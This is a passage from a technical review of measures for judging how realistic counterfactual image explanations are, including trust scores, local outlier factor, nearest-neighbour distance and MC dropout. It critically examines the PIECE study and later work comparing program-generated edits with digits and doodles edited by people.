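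Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which still makes mistakes on ambiguous images. In tests on data with a small or moderate number of measurements per example, the trust score identified correct labels better than the classifier's own confidence. It gave little or no improvement for image classifiers, and the result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, was essentially negative. The choice of layer made little difference.

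The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. It uses these quantities, where b is one of the k nearest neighbours of a:

reach(a, b) = the larger of d(a, b) and r_k(b)

local density(a) = 1 / [average of reach(a, b) over the k neighbours]

LOF(a) = average local density of the k neighbours / local density(a)

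An LOF near 1 means that the image lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. For example, if an image is 3 away from all its neighbours, and they are typically 1 away from their own neighbours, its LOF is 3. If they are typically 5 away from their own neighbours, every reachability distance is 5 and the LOF is 1. A distance that marks an outlier among uniform digits can therefore be normal among varied ones.

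LOF ignores class labels, so a neat 9 that a classifier has labelled "4" could have an LOF near 1 and a trust score well below 1. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, give this as a reason to use trust scores on counterfactual images. Correcting for local density doesn't always improve detection. On Sun and colleagues' contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, LOF wrongly accepted 40% of unfamiliar images, while the plain distance to the k-th nearest neighbour accepted 11%.

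### Distance and dropout as detectors

Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) made an early comparison between a distance-based score and MC dropout in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. Their score, which lies between 0 and 1, adds up e^(−distance) for the neighbours that have the predicted label and divides the result by the same sum over all k neighbours. Like the trust score, it compares distances with one another, and adding 10 to every distance would leave it unchanged.

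They measured the probability that an image the classifier labelled correctly scores higher than one it labelled wrongly. For MC dropout, they averaged the predictions from 100 passes and used the entropy of that average, so they tested the mean prediction and not how much the predictions varied between passes. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Score and network | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
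|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, entropy | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| Distance, ordinary training | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| Distance, trained to separate classes by distance | 0.853 | 0.824 |
| Distance, adversarial training | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Single-pass entropy, adversarial training | 0.851 | 0.816 |

Distance was a worse measure of confidence than dropout on ordinary networks and a better one only after special training. One kind of training added a penalty that pulled images of the same class together and pushed different classes apart. The other, adversarial training, included images with small changes designed to cause errors. On CIFAR-100, plain entropy from an adversarially trained network was only 0.002 behind the best distance score, so most of the gain could have come from the training rather than from measuring distance. The gain on STL-10 was clearer.

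Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, ran a similar comparison without any retraining. Their classifier of German traffic signs was 99.27% accurate. The variance over 100 dropout passes detected its errors best, and Mandelbaum and Weinshall's distance method did slightly worse. The classifier made only about 100 errors on 12,630 test images, so the small difference between the methods is uncertain.

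Ray used networks trained on CIFAR-10 to compare how well distance and dropout detect unfamiliar images rather than errors. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, pictures from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one.

| Score | House numbers | New classes | Noise | Average |
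|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus highest softmax probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations are from the closest class average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It performed poorly, so a distance in latent space isn't necessarily a good detector.

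Nearest-neighbour distance has a better average than dropout only because of the noise images. Without them, the averages are 0.86 for dropout and 0.85 for distance. Noise is the least relevant of the three to generated images, which normally have recognisable structure. The two methods also used different networks. The dropout network labelled 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly and the network used for distance labelled only 87.1%, so distance might have done better on the more accurate network. In Sun and colleagues' tests, with a network that was 94.2% accurate, distance clearly beat softmax probability on house numbers, at 0.955 against 0.913, whereas in Ray's tests it was slightly behind.

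House numbers are hard for distance methods because, as Ray explains, they look unlike the training photographs but produce activations in similar directions. Images that a person would never confuse can therefore be close together in latent space. None of these tests used generated images. A generator that works by raising a class score may move an image towards the region that the class occupies, however the image looks.

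### Real images as a yardstick

A raw distance to the nearest training image, such as 3.2, can't be interpreted on its own or compared across classifiers or training sets. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes all distances at that layer ten times larger without changing any prediction. Adding images to the training set can also lower the distance to the nearest one, but never raise it.

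A generated image's distance to its nearest training image can be compared with the same distance for real images that the network has not trained on. If half of those real images are more than 3.2 from their nearest training image, a generated image at 3.2 is at a typical distance. Training images are unsuitable for this comparison because each is at distance zero from itself. Excluding each image from its own search avoids this problem but is still not ideal, because the network has already adjusted to that image.

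Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a test on this comparison. Draw one generated image and one held-out real image at random, and let

Δ = probability that the generated image is farther from its nearest training image than the real one is

A perfect generator has Δ = 0.5. A value well above 0.5 means that its images are too far from the training data, and a value well below 0.5 means that they are suspiciously close. With 100 generated and 100 real images, there are 10,000 pairs. If the generated image is farther from its nearest training image in 3,000 of them, Δ is 0.3. A perfect generator would average 5,000 such pairs, with a standard deviation of about 409, so 3,000 is 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, which is too far to be explained by chance.

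### Copies

Unusually small distances are a warning sign of data-copying, in which a generator reproduces training images or slight variations of them. An exact copy has an NN distance of zero, the best possible score. That score is reasonable for a single picture, since a copy of a real digit looks like a real digit. But it is misleading when used to judge a method, because a generator that stored and replayed the training set would score better than any generator that drew convincing new digits. A copied digit may also have little to do with the image that a counterfactual explanation is supposed to alter.

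Meehan and colleagues use a simple model to show how copying arises. The model places a bell curve of width σ on each training image and samples new images from these curves. As σ approaches zero, the model fits the training data better, and its output turns into copies of the training images. Choosing σ by NN distance would lead to the smallest value. Testing the model on held-out images reveals the problem, because they lie between the training images, where a model with a tiny σ puts almost no probability.

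A single average over all generated images can miss copying, because regions where the images are too close to the training data can cancel out regions where they are too far away. Meehan and colleagues trained a generator on MNIST and used a clustering algorithm to divide the digits into regions. In one region, the generated digits were far too close to the training images, at 8.5 standard deviations below the expected count. In another, they were too far away, at 3.3 standard deviations above it. Testing each region separately avoids this cancellation, but *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a generator could still copy in regions too complicated for the clustering algorithm to find.

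### Fidelity scores built on neighbours

Many studies of generators report a fidelity score, meant to measure how realistic the generated images are as a group. Several of these scores extend NN distance. "Improved precision", for example, draws a ball around each real image that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, and counts a generated image as realistic if it falls inside any ball. This compares an image's distance with local distances between real images, which solves the problem of scale. But a real outlier whose neighbours are 20 away gets a ball of radius 20, and every poor image inside it counts as realistic. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports that precision scores of this kind are not robust to outliers and can fail to detect that two distributions are identical, and it proposes replacements.

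Räisä and colleagues tested the replacements, the older scores and several newer ones on artificial data for which the right answer is known, such as two bell curves that differ only in their averages. Every score failed many of the checks. The artificial data are much simpler than photographs, so a failure doesn't show that a score always ranks image generators wrongly. But Räisä and colleagues argue that real data probably contain several of the difficulties tested at once, so a score that fails on one may be useless even if it works on the others.

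One check, taken from Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, places the real and generated data on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre. The two sets never overlap, so fidelity should be low. In high-dimensional spaces, many scores are correctly low when one set is on the larger sphere but not when the other is.

A generated image can be closer to the training data than a new real image would be, even if no real image looks like it. If the real images lie at random on a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions, the directions of any two are almost perpendicular, so they are about √2, or 1.41, apart. A generated image on a sphere of radius 0.5, where there are no real images, is only about √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, away from the real ones.

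The grey bar between two strokes has a small pixel distance for a similar reason, since averaging images moves the result towards the middle of the data. Meehan and colleagues' test would flag such averages as copies. An unusually small distance can therefore come from copying or from blur, and comparing the generated image with its nearest training image by eye is a quick way to tell which.

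## The 2020 study that scored counterfactual images with both measures

Kenny and Keane used MC dropout and NN distance to compare PIECE (PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations), their method of making counterfactual images, with four others. PIECE beat the other methods on almost every score, and they concluded that its images were more plausible. But much of its advantage follows from how the methods work, and could appear even if people found its images no more realistic.

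### How PIECE alters an image

PIECE edits an image's latent representation and then looks for a picture to match. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, describe how it works for a given test image and target class:

1. For each unit in the chosen layer, use the target class's training images to estimate how often the unit is active (above zero) and how large its activation tends to be when it is.
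2. Mark as exceptional any activation in the test image that would be improbable for the target class.
3. Replace the exceptional activations with their expected values for that class.
4. Search a trained generator for an image whose latent representation is as close as possible to the edited one.

The first step has two parts because ReLU units often output exactly zero. If θ is the probability that a unit is active and f is the distribution of its activations above zero, the model for an activation x is

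p(x) = 1 − θ if x = 0, and θ f(x) if x > 0

Suppose a classifier has misclassified an 8 as a 3, so the target class is 8. One unit outputs zero for this image, which happens for only 2% of training 8s. If the user has set the threshold for "improbable" at 5%, PIECE replaces the zero with the unit's expected value for 8s, perhaps 1.4. Another unit is active for this image but for only 3% of training 8s, so PIECE lowers its activation to nearly zero. A third unit is active for this image and for 60% of training 8s, so PIECE does not change it unless its activation is unusually high or low for an 8.

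The result of these edits, x′, is a list of activations and not yet a picture. PIECE uses the generator from a generative adversarial network to turn it into one. If G(z) is the picture that the generator draws from input z, and C(G(z)) is the classifier's latent representation of that picture, the search looks for

z′ = the z that minimises ‖C(G(z)) − x′‖²

and returns G(z′). There may be no picture that produces exactly x′, in which case the search settles for the closest one it can find.

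Many very different images, including some that look like noise, can have nearly the same latent representation. The search avoids most of these because it can return only images the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on real images. Any realism in the result therefore comes largely from the generator. Delaney and colleagues cite PIECE as an example of the argument that generative models should make counterfactuals more realistic and less uncertain.

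### The four other methods

Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with these methods:

- Min-Edit changes the image step by step towards the target class and stops as soon as the label changes.
- C-Min-Edit, the constrained version, does the same but also penalises distance from the original.
- CEM, the Contrastive Explanations Method, looks for something missing from the image, such as a stroke, that would change the label if it were added.
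- Proto-CF steers the search towards a prototype, a typical representation of the target class.

Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit stop at the decision boundary, where the original and target classes have equal scores. In this experiment, PIECE changed every exceptional feature, so it could continue well past the boundary.

Alibi's *Counterfactual instances on MNIST* is a tutorial for the software library that Kenny and Keane used to run CEM and Proto-CF. It describes a basic search that keeps the new image close to the original but still aims for a chosen probability of the target class, typically 1.

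### Test images and scores

The MNIST test used 163 digits. The classifier had labelled 60 of them correctly, six for each digit, and another 62 correctly but with a softmax probability below 0.8. The remaining 41 were all the digits it had got wrong. The CIFAR-10 test used 60 photographs, 30 labelled correctly and 30 incorrectly, with three per class in each group. CEM and Proto-CF had been developed on MNIST, so Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with only the two minimal-edit methods on CIFAR-10.

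The researchers note that there is no agreed benchmark for plausibility. They originally considered two scores from earlier work, IM1 and IM2, but replaced IM2 with MC dropout because IM2 can be hard to interpret. They chose dropout because it is commonly used to detect out-of-distribution images, which concerns how closely an image resembles the training data rather than how it looks to people.

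Kenny and Keane ran each image through the classifier 1,000 times with dropout on and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the outputs. They treated a higher mean and a lower standard deviation as better. They measured NN distance in the layer just before the output. With a standard deviation of 0.24, the mean of 1,000 passes has a standard error of 0.008, so random sampling of the dropout masks can't account for the large differences they found.

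| Method | MC-Mean, MNIST | MC-Std, MNIST | NN distance, MNIST | MC-Mean, CIFAR-10 | MC-Std, CIFAR-10 | NN distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.52 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| C-Min-Edit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 1.50 |
| Proto-CF | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1.02 | – | – | – |
| CEM | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| PIECE | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.17 |

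PIECE's NN distance was 60% lower than Min-Edit's on MNIST but only 21% lower on CIFAR-10, even though its Monte Carlo dropout mean was nearly as high on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement in distance. All the differences in the table were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Proto-CF failed to find a counterfactual for 20 of the 163 digits, and CEM failed for 25. The other three methods found one every time. If the averages for Proto-CF and CEM leave out the failures, they cover fewer digits than the other methods' averages, and possibly easier ones.

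In their 2020 abstract, Kenny and Keane wrote that PIECE generates the "most plausible" counterfactuals. In the version published in 2021, they changed this to "highly plausible". They based the claim on computed measures in both versions.

### Confidence at the decision boundary

When two classes are tied and the others have almost no probability, each of the two has a probability of about 0.5. A method that stops as soon as the target class becomes the most probable will therefore give it a probability only slightly above 0.5. The minimal-edit methods stop this way, and their means on MNIST, 0.52 and 0.50, are about what we would expect.

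The match is looser on CIFAR-10, where the means were 0.61 and 0.45. The last step of an edit can carry the image some way past the boundary. The mean can fall below 0.5 because, with ten classes, the leading class can have less than half of the probability. Averaging over dropout masks can also give a different probability from a single pass without dropout. CEM and Proto-CF work differently from the minimal-edit methods, but their means of 0.62 and 0.53 suggest that their edits usually ended near the boundary too.

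The limit on the spread for a given mean explains some of PIECE's advantage, since a mean of 0.99 allows a spread of at most 0.10. The shape of the softmax curve can explain the rest, because the same variation in scores changes the probability less when an image is farther from the decision boundary. Suppose the gap between the target class's score and the original class's score varies across dropout passes with a standard deviation of 1. An average gap of 0, as at the boundary, gives probabilities with a mean of 0.50 and a spread of about 0.21, while an average gap of 4.6 gives a mean of about 0.98 and a spread of about 0.02.

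These figures are close to the real ones for Min-Edit and PIECE on MNIST, even though the scores in the example vary by the same amount in both cases. So the difference between 0.24 and 0.02 doesn't necessarily mean that the dropout masks changed the scores more for Min-Edit's images. Kenny and Keane could have checked this by reporting the spread of the scores before the softmax, or by comparing images with the same mean.

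It is also debatable whether a counterfactual should have a high mean at all. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) write that a good counterfactual takes the user "just over the decision boundary", into the closest possible world with a different outcome. A method that did this would get a mean near 0.5 and therefore a poor plausibility score. An image well past the boundary is a clearer example of the target class and may be easier to understand, but it may also include changes that weren't needed to alter the label. Kenny and Keane don't report how far each counterfactual in their first experiment was from its original, so the experiment can't show how much more PIECE changed the images to get higher confidence.

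### How far the boundary is from the training images

NN distance looks like separate evidence, since it compares an image with the training data directly. But Kenny and Keane measured it in the layer from which the classifier computes its final scores. The gap between two classes' scores is a linear function of the latent representation x:

g = w · x + b

Here w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b is a constant. Moving the representation by a distance d can change g by at most ‖w‖ × d, so for an image on the boundary, where g = 0,

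distance to a training image ≥ |g of that training image| / ‖w‖

For example, if the classifier gives a training image of an 8 a probability of 0.993 of being an 8 rather than a 3, its gap is about 5. If w has a length of 5, every image on the boundary between 8 and 3 is at least a distance of 1 from that training image.

Training pushes the correct class's score well above the others for most training images. An image on the boundary must therefore be some distance from all but the few training images that the classifier remains unsure about. This is true whether the image is a poor imitation of a digit or a real scrawl by a person. The NN distances of about 1.0 for the four other methods on MNIST may largely reflect this minimum distance.

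PIECE has a further advantage because it changes activations in the same layer that Kenny and Keane used to measure distance. It replaces unusual activations with values typical of the target class, then searches for a picture that reproduces them. Success in this search tends to bring the picture's representation closer to those of the class's training images, so NN distance partly measures how well PIECE met its own objective. Measuring distance in an earlier layer, or in a different classifier, would have been a more independent test.

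The three scores also don't measure how much PIECE's generator contributes to realism. A noise image with the same latent representation as one of PIECE's digits would have the same NN distance and, if dropout were applied only after the layer that produces this representation, the same dropout scores.

### Missing comparisons with real digits

The main text gives no NN distance for real digits that the classifier hadn't trained on, so 0.41 could be typical of new handwriting. It could also be unusually small, perhaps because replacing unusual activations with expected ones has removed the normal variation between digits.

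The unedited test digits would also have been a useful comparison. The classifier had misclassified or given uncertain predictions for 103 of the 163, so these digits probably started near a decision boundary. Min-Edit might change such a digit very little, leaving its NN distance almost the same. Part of Min-Edit's average of 1.02 could therefore come from unusual handwriting in the original digits rather than from damage done by the edit.

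Separate results for the three groups of digits would help test this. If Min-Edit's distances were large mainly for the 41 misread digits, the original handwriting would be the likely cause. If they were equally large for the 60 digits that the classifier labelled correctly, that would point more to the position of the boundary than to the handwriting.

A program that ignored the test image and always returned a training image of the target class would also do well on these scores. Its NN distance would be 0, and its dropout mean would usually be high and steady. Evaluating counterfactual images therefore also requires measuring how much of the original image they preserve.

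### The correlation between the two measures

On MNIST, Kenny and Keane found that NN distance had a correlation of −0.8 with the dropout mean and 0.82 with the spread. Images closer to the training data tended to have higher and steadier probabilities. They concluded that counterfactuals more grounded in the training data are more likely to be plausible.

That conclusion assumes that the dropout scores measure plausibility, which the study needed to test. Nobody rated the images, so the correlation shows only that two proxies agree. Some agreement is expected because both come from the same classifier. An image whose latent representation is very close to that of a confidently classified training image will usually get a similar probability, while an image on the decision boundary has a probability near 0.5 and is farther from such training images.

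The correlation may also come mainly from the difference between PIECE and the other methods. Kenny and Keane describe it as covering all their MNIST results, which suggests they pooled the five methods. PIECE's images average 0.41 for distance and 0.99 for the mean, while the other methods' images average about 1.02 and 0.54. Even if distance and confidence were unrelated within each method, pooling these two clusters would produce a strong correlation.

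For example, suppose PIECE supplies 163 of the 770 images that remain after leaving out the 45 failures. Suppose also that within each cluster, the distances and means are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.10. The pooled correlation would be about −0.79, almost exactly the reported value. An image's distance would then indicate which cluster it probably came from, but would not help identify which of PIECE's own images had the highest confidence.

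The standard deviations in this example are invented, and the real data may also have a correlation within each method. Calculating the correlation separately for PIECE and for Min-Edit would show whether they do. To help a user choose the best of several PIECE images, NN distance has to predict differences among those images, and the pooled correlation doesn't show whether it can.

### Images that stop before the label changes

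Kenny and Keane also tested semi-factual explanations, which describe a change that would not alter the outcome. In the example of the refused loan, a semi-factual might be that the bank would have refused even if the applicant's salary had been three times higher. For images, the aim is to change the picture as much as possible without changing its label.

PIECE produces these by changing exceptional features one at a time and stopping just before the label would change. Kenny and Keane compared it with the two minimal-edit methods on the 60 correctly labelled MNIST digits. They measured success by pixel distance from the original, with larger distances being better. They also compared the methods after PIECE had made 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its changes, letting the minimal-edit methods move the same distance in the latent representation each time.

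PIECE's images had significantly larger pixel distances at every stage. Matching the methods on latent distance makes this comparison fairer than the one in the first experiment, where some edits stopped at the boundary and others went past it. But pixel distance can be large even when a stroke has shifted only slightly.

Kenny and Keane then applied the plausibility measures to PIECE's images at each of the four stages. The dropout mean, the spread and NN distance all changed significantly, while IM1 and IM2 did not. Kenny and Keane suggest the measures that changed may be more sensitive. They also describe "a clear trade-off" between the dropout measures and NN distance, and say that better semi-factuals may sacrifice some plausibility.

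Some loss of confidence is unavoidable in this test because a good semi-factual has to end just before the decision boundary. Its probability must therefore fall towards 0.5, and its spread will normally rise. The same would happen with real handwritten digits that gradually changed from a 4 to a 9, so the fall in confidence doesn't show that the images became less realistic.

The trade-off also fits poorly with the conclusion of the first experiment, in which NN distance and the dropout scores improved together. If the trade-off means that NN distance improved while the dropout scores got worse, a user would have to decide which measure to rely on. If IM1 and IM2 stayed the same while the other measures changed, they may be less sensitive, as Kenny and Keane suggest, or the pictures may have remained equally plausible. Ratings from people at each of the four stages could distinguish between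 these two explanations.

### Evidence from outside the classifier

Two other measures in the first experiment don't rely on the classifier's probabilities or latent representations. Both favour PIECE on MNIST, and one provides the study's best evidence that PIECE's pictures resemble the digits they are meant to show.

IM1 is the weaker of the two measures. It uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. One is trained only on images of the original class and the other only on images of the target class. IM1 is the target autoencoder's reconstruction error divided by the original autoencoder's error, so a value below 1 means the target autoencoder reconstructs the image better. PIECE's average on MNIST was 0.72, compared with 0.91 for Min-Edit, 0.93 for C-Min-Edit, 1.13 for CEM and 1.28 for Proto-CF.

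IM1 compares two classes, so it also tends to reward edits that go further towards the target. An image halfway between an 8 and a 3 might have a ratio near 1, however convincing it looked. If both autoencoders reconstruct an image badly but the target autoencoder does slightly better, the ratio is still below 1. On CIFAR-10, the average IM1 score was 1.15 for PIECE, 1.17 for Min-Edit and 1.21 for C-Min-Edit, but PIECE's advantage was not statistically significant.

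The second measure, substitutability, tests whether the counterfactual images could replace real training data. Kenny and Keane gave each method's MNIST images to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new digit by comparing its pixels with those of the stored images, and used it to label the real MNIST test digits. With the full training set of 60,000 real digits, this classifier is 97% accurate. Substitutability is the classifier's accuracy with a method's images, as a percentage of that figure.

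PIECE scored 69.3, meaning its images led to correct labels for about 67% of real test digits. CEM scored 43.9, Min-Edit 42.9, C-Min-Edit 40.3 and Proto-CF 34.8, so their images led to correct labels for between 34% and 43%. An edited 8 that is labelled as a 3 but still looks like an 8 causes the nearest-neighbour classifier to mislabel real 8s. PIECE's higher score suggests that its images more often had the overall shape of the target digit. The classifier compares pixels, so a change too small for a person to notice would be unlikely to achieve this.

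With only 163 stored images, even real digits would score lower than the full training set, and Kenny and Keane don't report how much lower. If 163 real digits with the same mix of labels scored 72, PIECE's 69.3 would be impressive, but if they scored 90, PIECE would still fall well short. Also, the measure tests whether images are useful for telling digits apart, and a blurred digit can be useful for that without looking handwritten.

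PIECE found a counterfactual for every MNIST digit in the test. On average, the classifier gave these images the target label with high and steady probability, and their representations were closer to the training data than those of images from the other methods. Together with the substitutability result, this is good evidence that PIECE can turn one digit into a recognisable example of another. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is weaker because the advantage in NN distance was smaller, the IM1 result was inconclusive and there was no substitutability test.

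None of this measures how real the pictures look to people. The group did run user tests on other kinds of explanation. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), reports that explanations based on nearest neighbours made a classifier's mistakes seem less incorrect to people, but this finding doesn't show whether a generated digit could pass for handwriting.

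A more direct test would give both methods the same stopping rule. Min-Edit could continue until its images reached a probability of 0.99, or PIECE could stop at the first change that altered the label. People could then look at the images mixed with real held-out digits and judge which were handwritten. If they still judged more of PIECE's images to be handwritten when the classifier was equally confident in both sets, PIECE's advantage in realism could not come only from going further past the decision boundary. Comparing these judgements with NN distance and the dropout scores, separately for each method, would show whether either measure predicts realism.

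## Follow-up tests with trust scores and human-drawn images

Kenny and Keane compared the output of several programs. Keane then co-wrote two studies that also scored images from other sources. One used real training digits and pictures of clothing, and the other used digits and doodles that people had edited by hand.

### Clothing given to a digit classifier

In the earlier study, from 2021, Delaney and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on the clothing images in the Fashion-MNIST test set. They recorded the softmax probability, the mean and spread over 100 dropout passes, the local outlier factor (LOF) and the trust score, which is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. For the trust score, they measured distances in raw pixels to the tenth-closest training image of each class.

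The softmax probability was often high even when the image wasn't a digit. The network was frequently about 99% confident that a picture of a shirt was an 8. It gave a picture of trousers a 99.21% probability of being a 7, but the trust score was only 0.907, which means that another digit class was closer to the picture than the 7s were.

Clothing images had significantly lower trust scores than digits (p < 0.01). Images that LOF marked as outliers had an average trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the others. Prototype digits, chosen as typical of their classes, averaged 1.56. The trust score and LOF both compare distances to the same training images, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The study doesn't report what share of the clothing images a trust score cut-off would detect.

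The dropout mean and the trust score had a correlation of about 0.78, and Delaney and colleagues concluded that trust scores are a useful proxy for uncertainty. This is better evidence than the similar correlation in Kenny and Keane's study, where both measures came from the same network's latent representation. Here, the distances came from pixels and the network contributed only the predicted label. But Delaney and colleagues don't specify which images they used to calculate the correlation. If they pooled digits and clothing, it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. They also don't give the dropout mean for the shirts that the network confidently labelled 8, so it is unclear whether repeated passes would have exposed those errors. They write that user studies will be needed to confirm the findings.

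### A real 5 and a generated 5

In their second experiment, the researchers used three methods to make counterfactuals for the 107 MNIST test digits that the network had misclassified. The simplest retrieved the training image from another class that was closest in pixels. The other two were Proto-CF and a minimal-edit search that aimed for a probability of 0.5 for a new label.

In one example, the network labelled a handwritten 5 as a 3. The retrieved 5 had a dropout mean of 0.99, a spread of 0.03 and a trust score of 1.18. Proto-CF's image had a mean of 0.56, a spread of 0.30 and a trust score of 1.00. The retrieved image, a genuine handwritten digit, did better on all three measures.

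Any measure of realism should pass this check, but the check is easy because the network had already trained on the retrieved 5. If the researchers had measured distance to the closest image instead of the tenth closest, the retrieved 5 would have matched itself and its trust score would have been infinite.

Across all the misclassified digits, the retrieved images had an average dropout mean of about 0.93. PIECE's generated digits averaged 0.99 in the 2020 study, but the networks and test digits were different, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Still, real handwriting can evidently have a mean below 0.99, and raising a generated digit's mean from 0.93 to 0.99 may not make it more realistic.

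The mean and spread of the dropout scores rank the other two methods differently. The minimal-edit images had a higher mean than Proto-CF's (0.761 against 0.667) but also a larger spread (0.294 against 0.242), so the choice between them depends on whether a user prefers a high mean or a low spread.

The minimal edits often looked the same as the original digits to a person, so they should be about as realistic as handwriting. Their average trust score was 1.017, which Delaney and colleagues note was almost identical to that of the unedited digits. Genuine but misclassified handwriting therefore scored only slightly above the study's 0.971 for clothing. A trust score near 1 can mean that an image is far from every class, or that it is a real digit lying between two of them.

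### Digits and doodles edited by people

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make the counterfactuals themselves. Each participant saw a misclassified image, the program's label and the correct label, then used a simple pen-and-eraser tool to change the image to help the program label it correctly. For example, someone might extend a stroke of a 5 that the program had labelled as a 3.

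In the main experiment, 42 computer science students each edited the same 50 digits. Half received the ordinary instructions, and the others were told to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot with five students used 30 doodles from Google's QuickDraw collection, whose contributors had 20 seconds to draw each object. The doodle classifier had five classes: bicycle, giraffe, helicopter, mushroom and pizza.

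The researchers gave the same 80 images to Min-Edit, CEM, Proto-CF (which the paper calls VLK) and a fourth program, Revise. Revise compresses the misclassified image with a kind of autoencoder, then changes the compressed version in small steps, rebuilding the picture each time, until the classifier assigns the target label.

People changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM and Proto-CF did, measured by pixel distance from the originals. Revise's changes were about as large as people's. The students asked to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than the first three programs.

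People and programs also made different kinds of edits. When the classifier had labelled a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs that found a counterfactual made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels. People drew the missing parts of an unfinished pizza.

### Averaging the drawings

Each program produced one image per misclassified digit, but people produced 42. To compare them one to one, Delaney and colleagues calculated the centroid of the human images, which is their pixel-by-pixel average. If 28 of 42 people make a black pixel white and the others leave it black, its average value is 0.67 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Parts of the digit that nobody edits stay sharp in the average, while a stroke that people add in slightly different places becomes a grey blur.

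This averaging doesn't explain why human edits were larger, because it can make the typical edit look smaller than it was, but not larger. Suppose two people each add a white stroke of 20 pixels in different places. Each drawing is √20, or 4.5, from the original in Euclidean distance. Their average has 40 half-bright pixels and is √10, or 3.2, from the original.

The effect of averaging on the dropout scores is harder to predict. One person's shaky line has little influence on an average of 42 drawings, which could raise the classifier's confidence. But the classifier had trained on digits with mostly clean strokes, so the grey smears in an average image might lower its confidence. The score of an average image also isn't the average of the individual scores. The researchers have published the drawings, so anyone could score all 2,250 separately and see how much the averaging matters.

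### Scores for the digits

| Source of the images | MC-Mean | MC-Std | IM1 | LOF | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.72 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.17 |
| Proto-CF | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.25 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.76 |
| People (averaged drawings) | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.05 |

The LOF here is a rescaled version, centred on zero, in which higher values mean that an image fits better with the training data.

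The human images had the highest dropout mean and the lowest spread, both by wide margins. Participants got no feedback from the classifier, so they could not adjust their drawings to raise its confidence. The mean of 0.94 therefore shows that when people changed a badly formed digit in ways they thought would make it clear, the classifier usually had high confidence in the result.

The other scores differ much less between the human-drawn and program-generated images. All the IM1 values lie between 0.98 and 1.04. The substitutability score compares the images with 50 real prototype digits. Using those prototypes, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels 75.57% of the MNIST test set correctly. Using the human images, it labels about 37.8% correctly, and using Proto-CF's, about 37.2%, a difference of roughly 60 digits in 10,000. Delaney and colleagues report significance tests for the size of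 the edits but none for the scores in the table.

The researchers interpret the LOF result as a sign that human images are better grounded in the target class than minimal edits are. Human images scored 0.06 and minimal edits scored 0.04, but LOF ignores class labels, so it can't show which class an image belongs to. Proto-CF and Revise both scored higher than the human images, with Revise at 0.32.

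This may be because LOF compares pixels. An autoencoder rebuilds images from features common to the training images, and its output is often smooth and slightly blurred, which tends to reduce pixel distances. Strokes drawn with a computer tool may also differ in thickness from the pen strokes in MNIST.

Delaney and colleagues describe Revise's digits, like the human ones, as well-formed and almost prototypical. But Revise had the lowest mean dropout score of all, 0.33, which the researchers took to mean that its images were distributed very differently from the human ones. If their visual impression is right, the classifier was unsure about digits that a person could read easily. However, they formed that impression by looking at examples themselves and didn't ask participants to judge the images.

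### Revise and the doodles

| Source of the images | MC-Mean | MC-Std | IM1 | LOF | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.34 | 0.21 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 41.29 |
| CEM | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 41.46 |
| Proto-CF | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 45.85 |
| Revise | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 49.42 |
| People (averaged drawings) | 0.71 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 55.98 |

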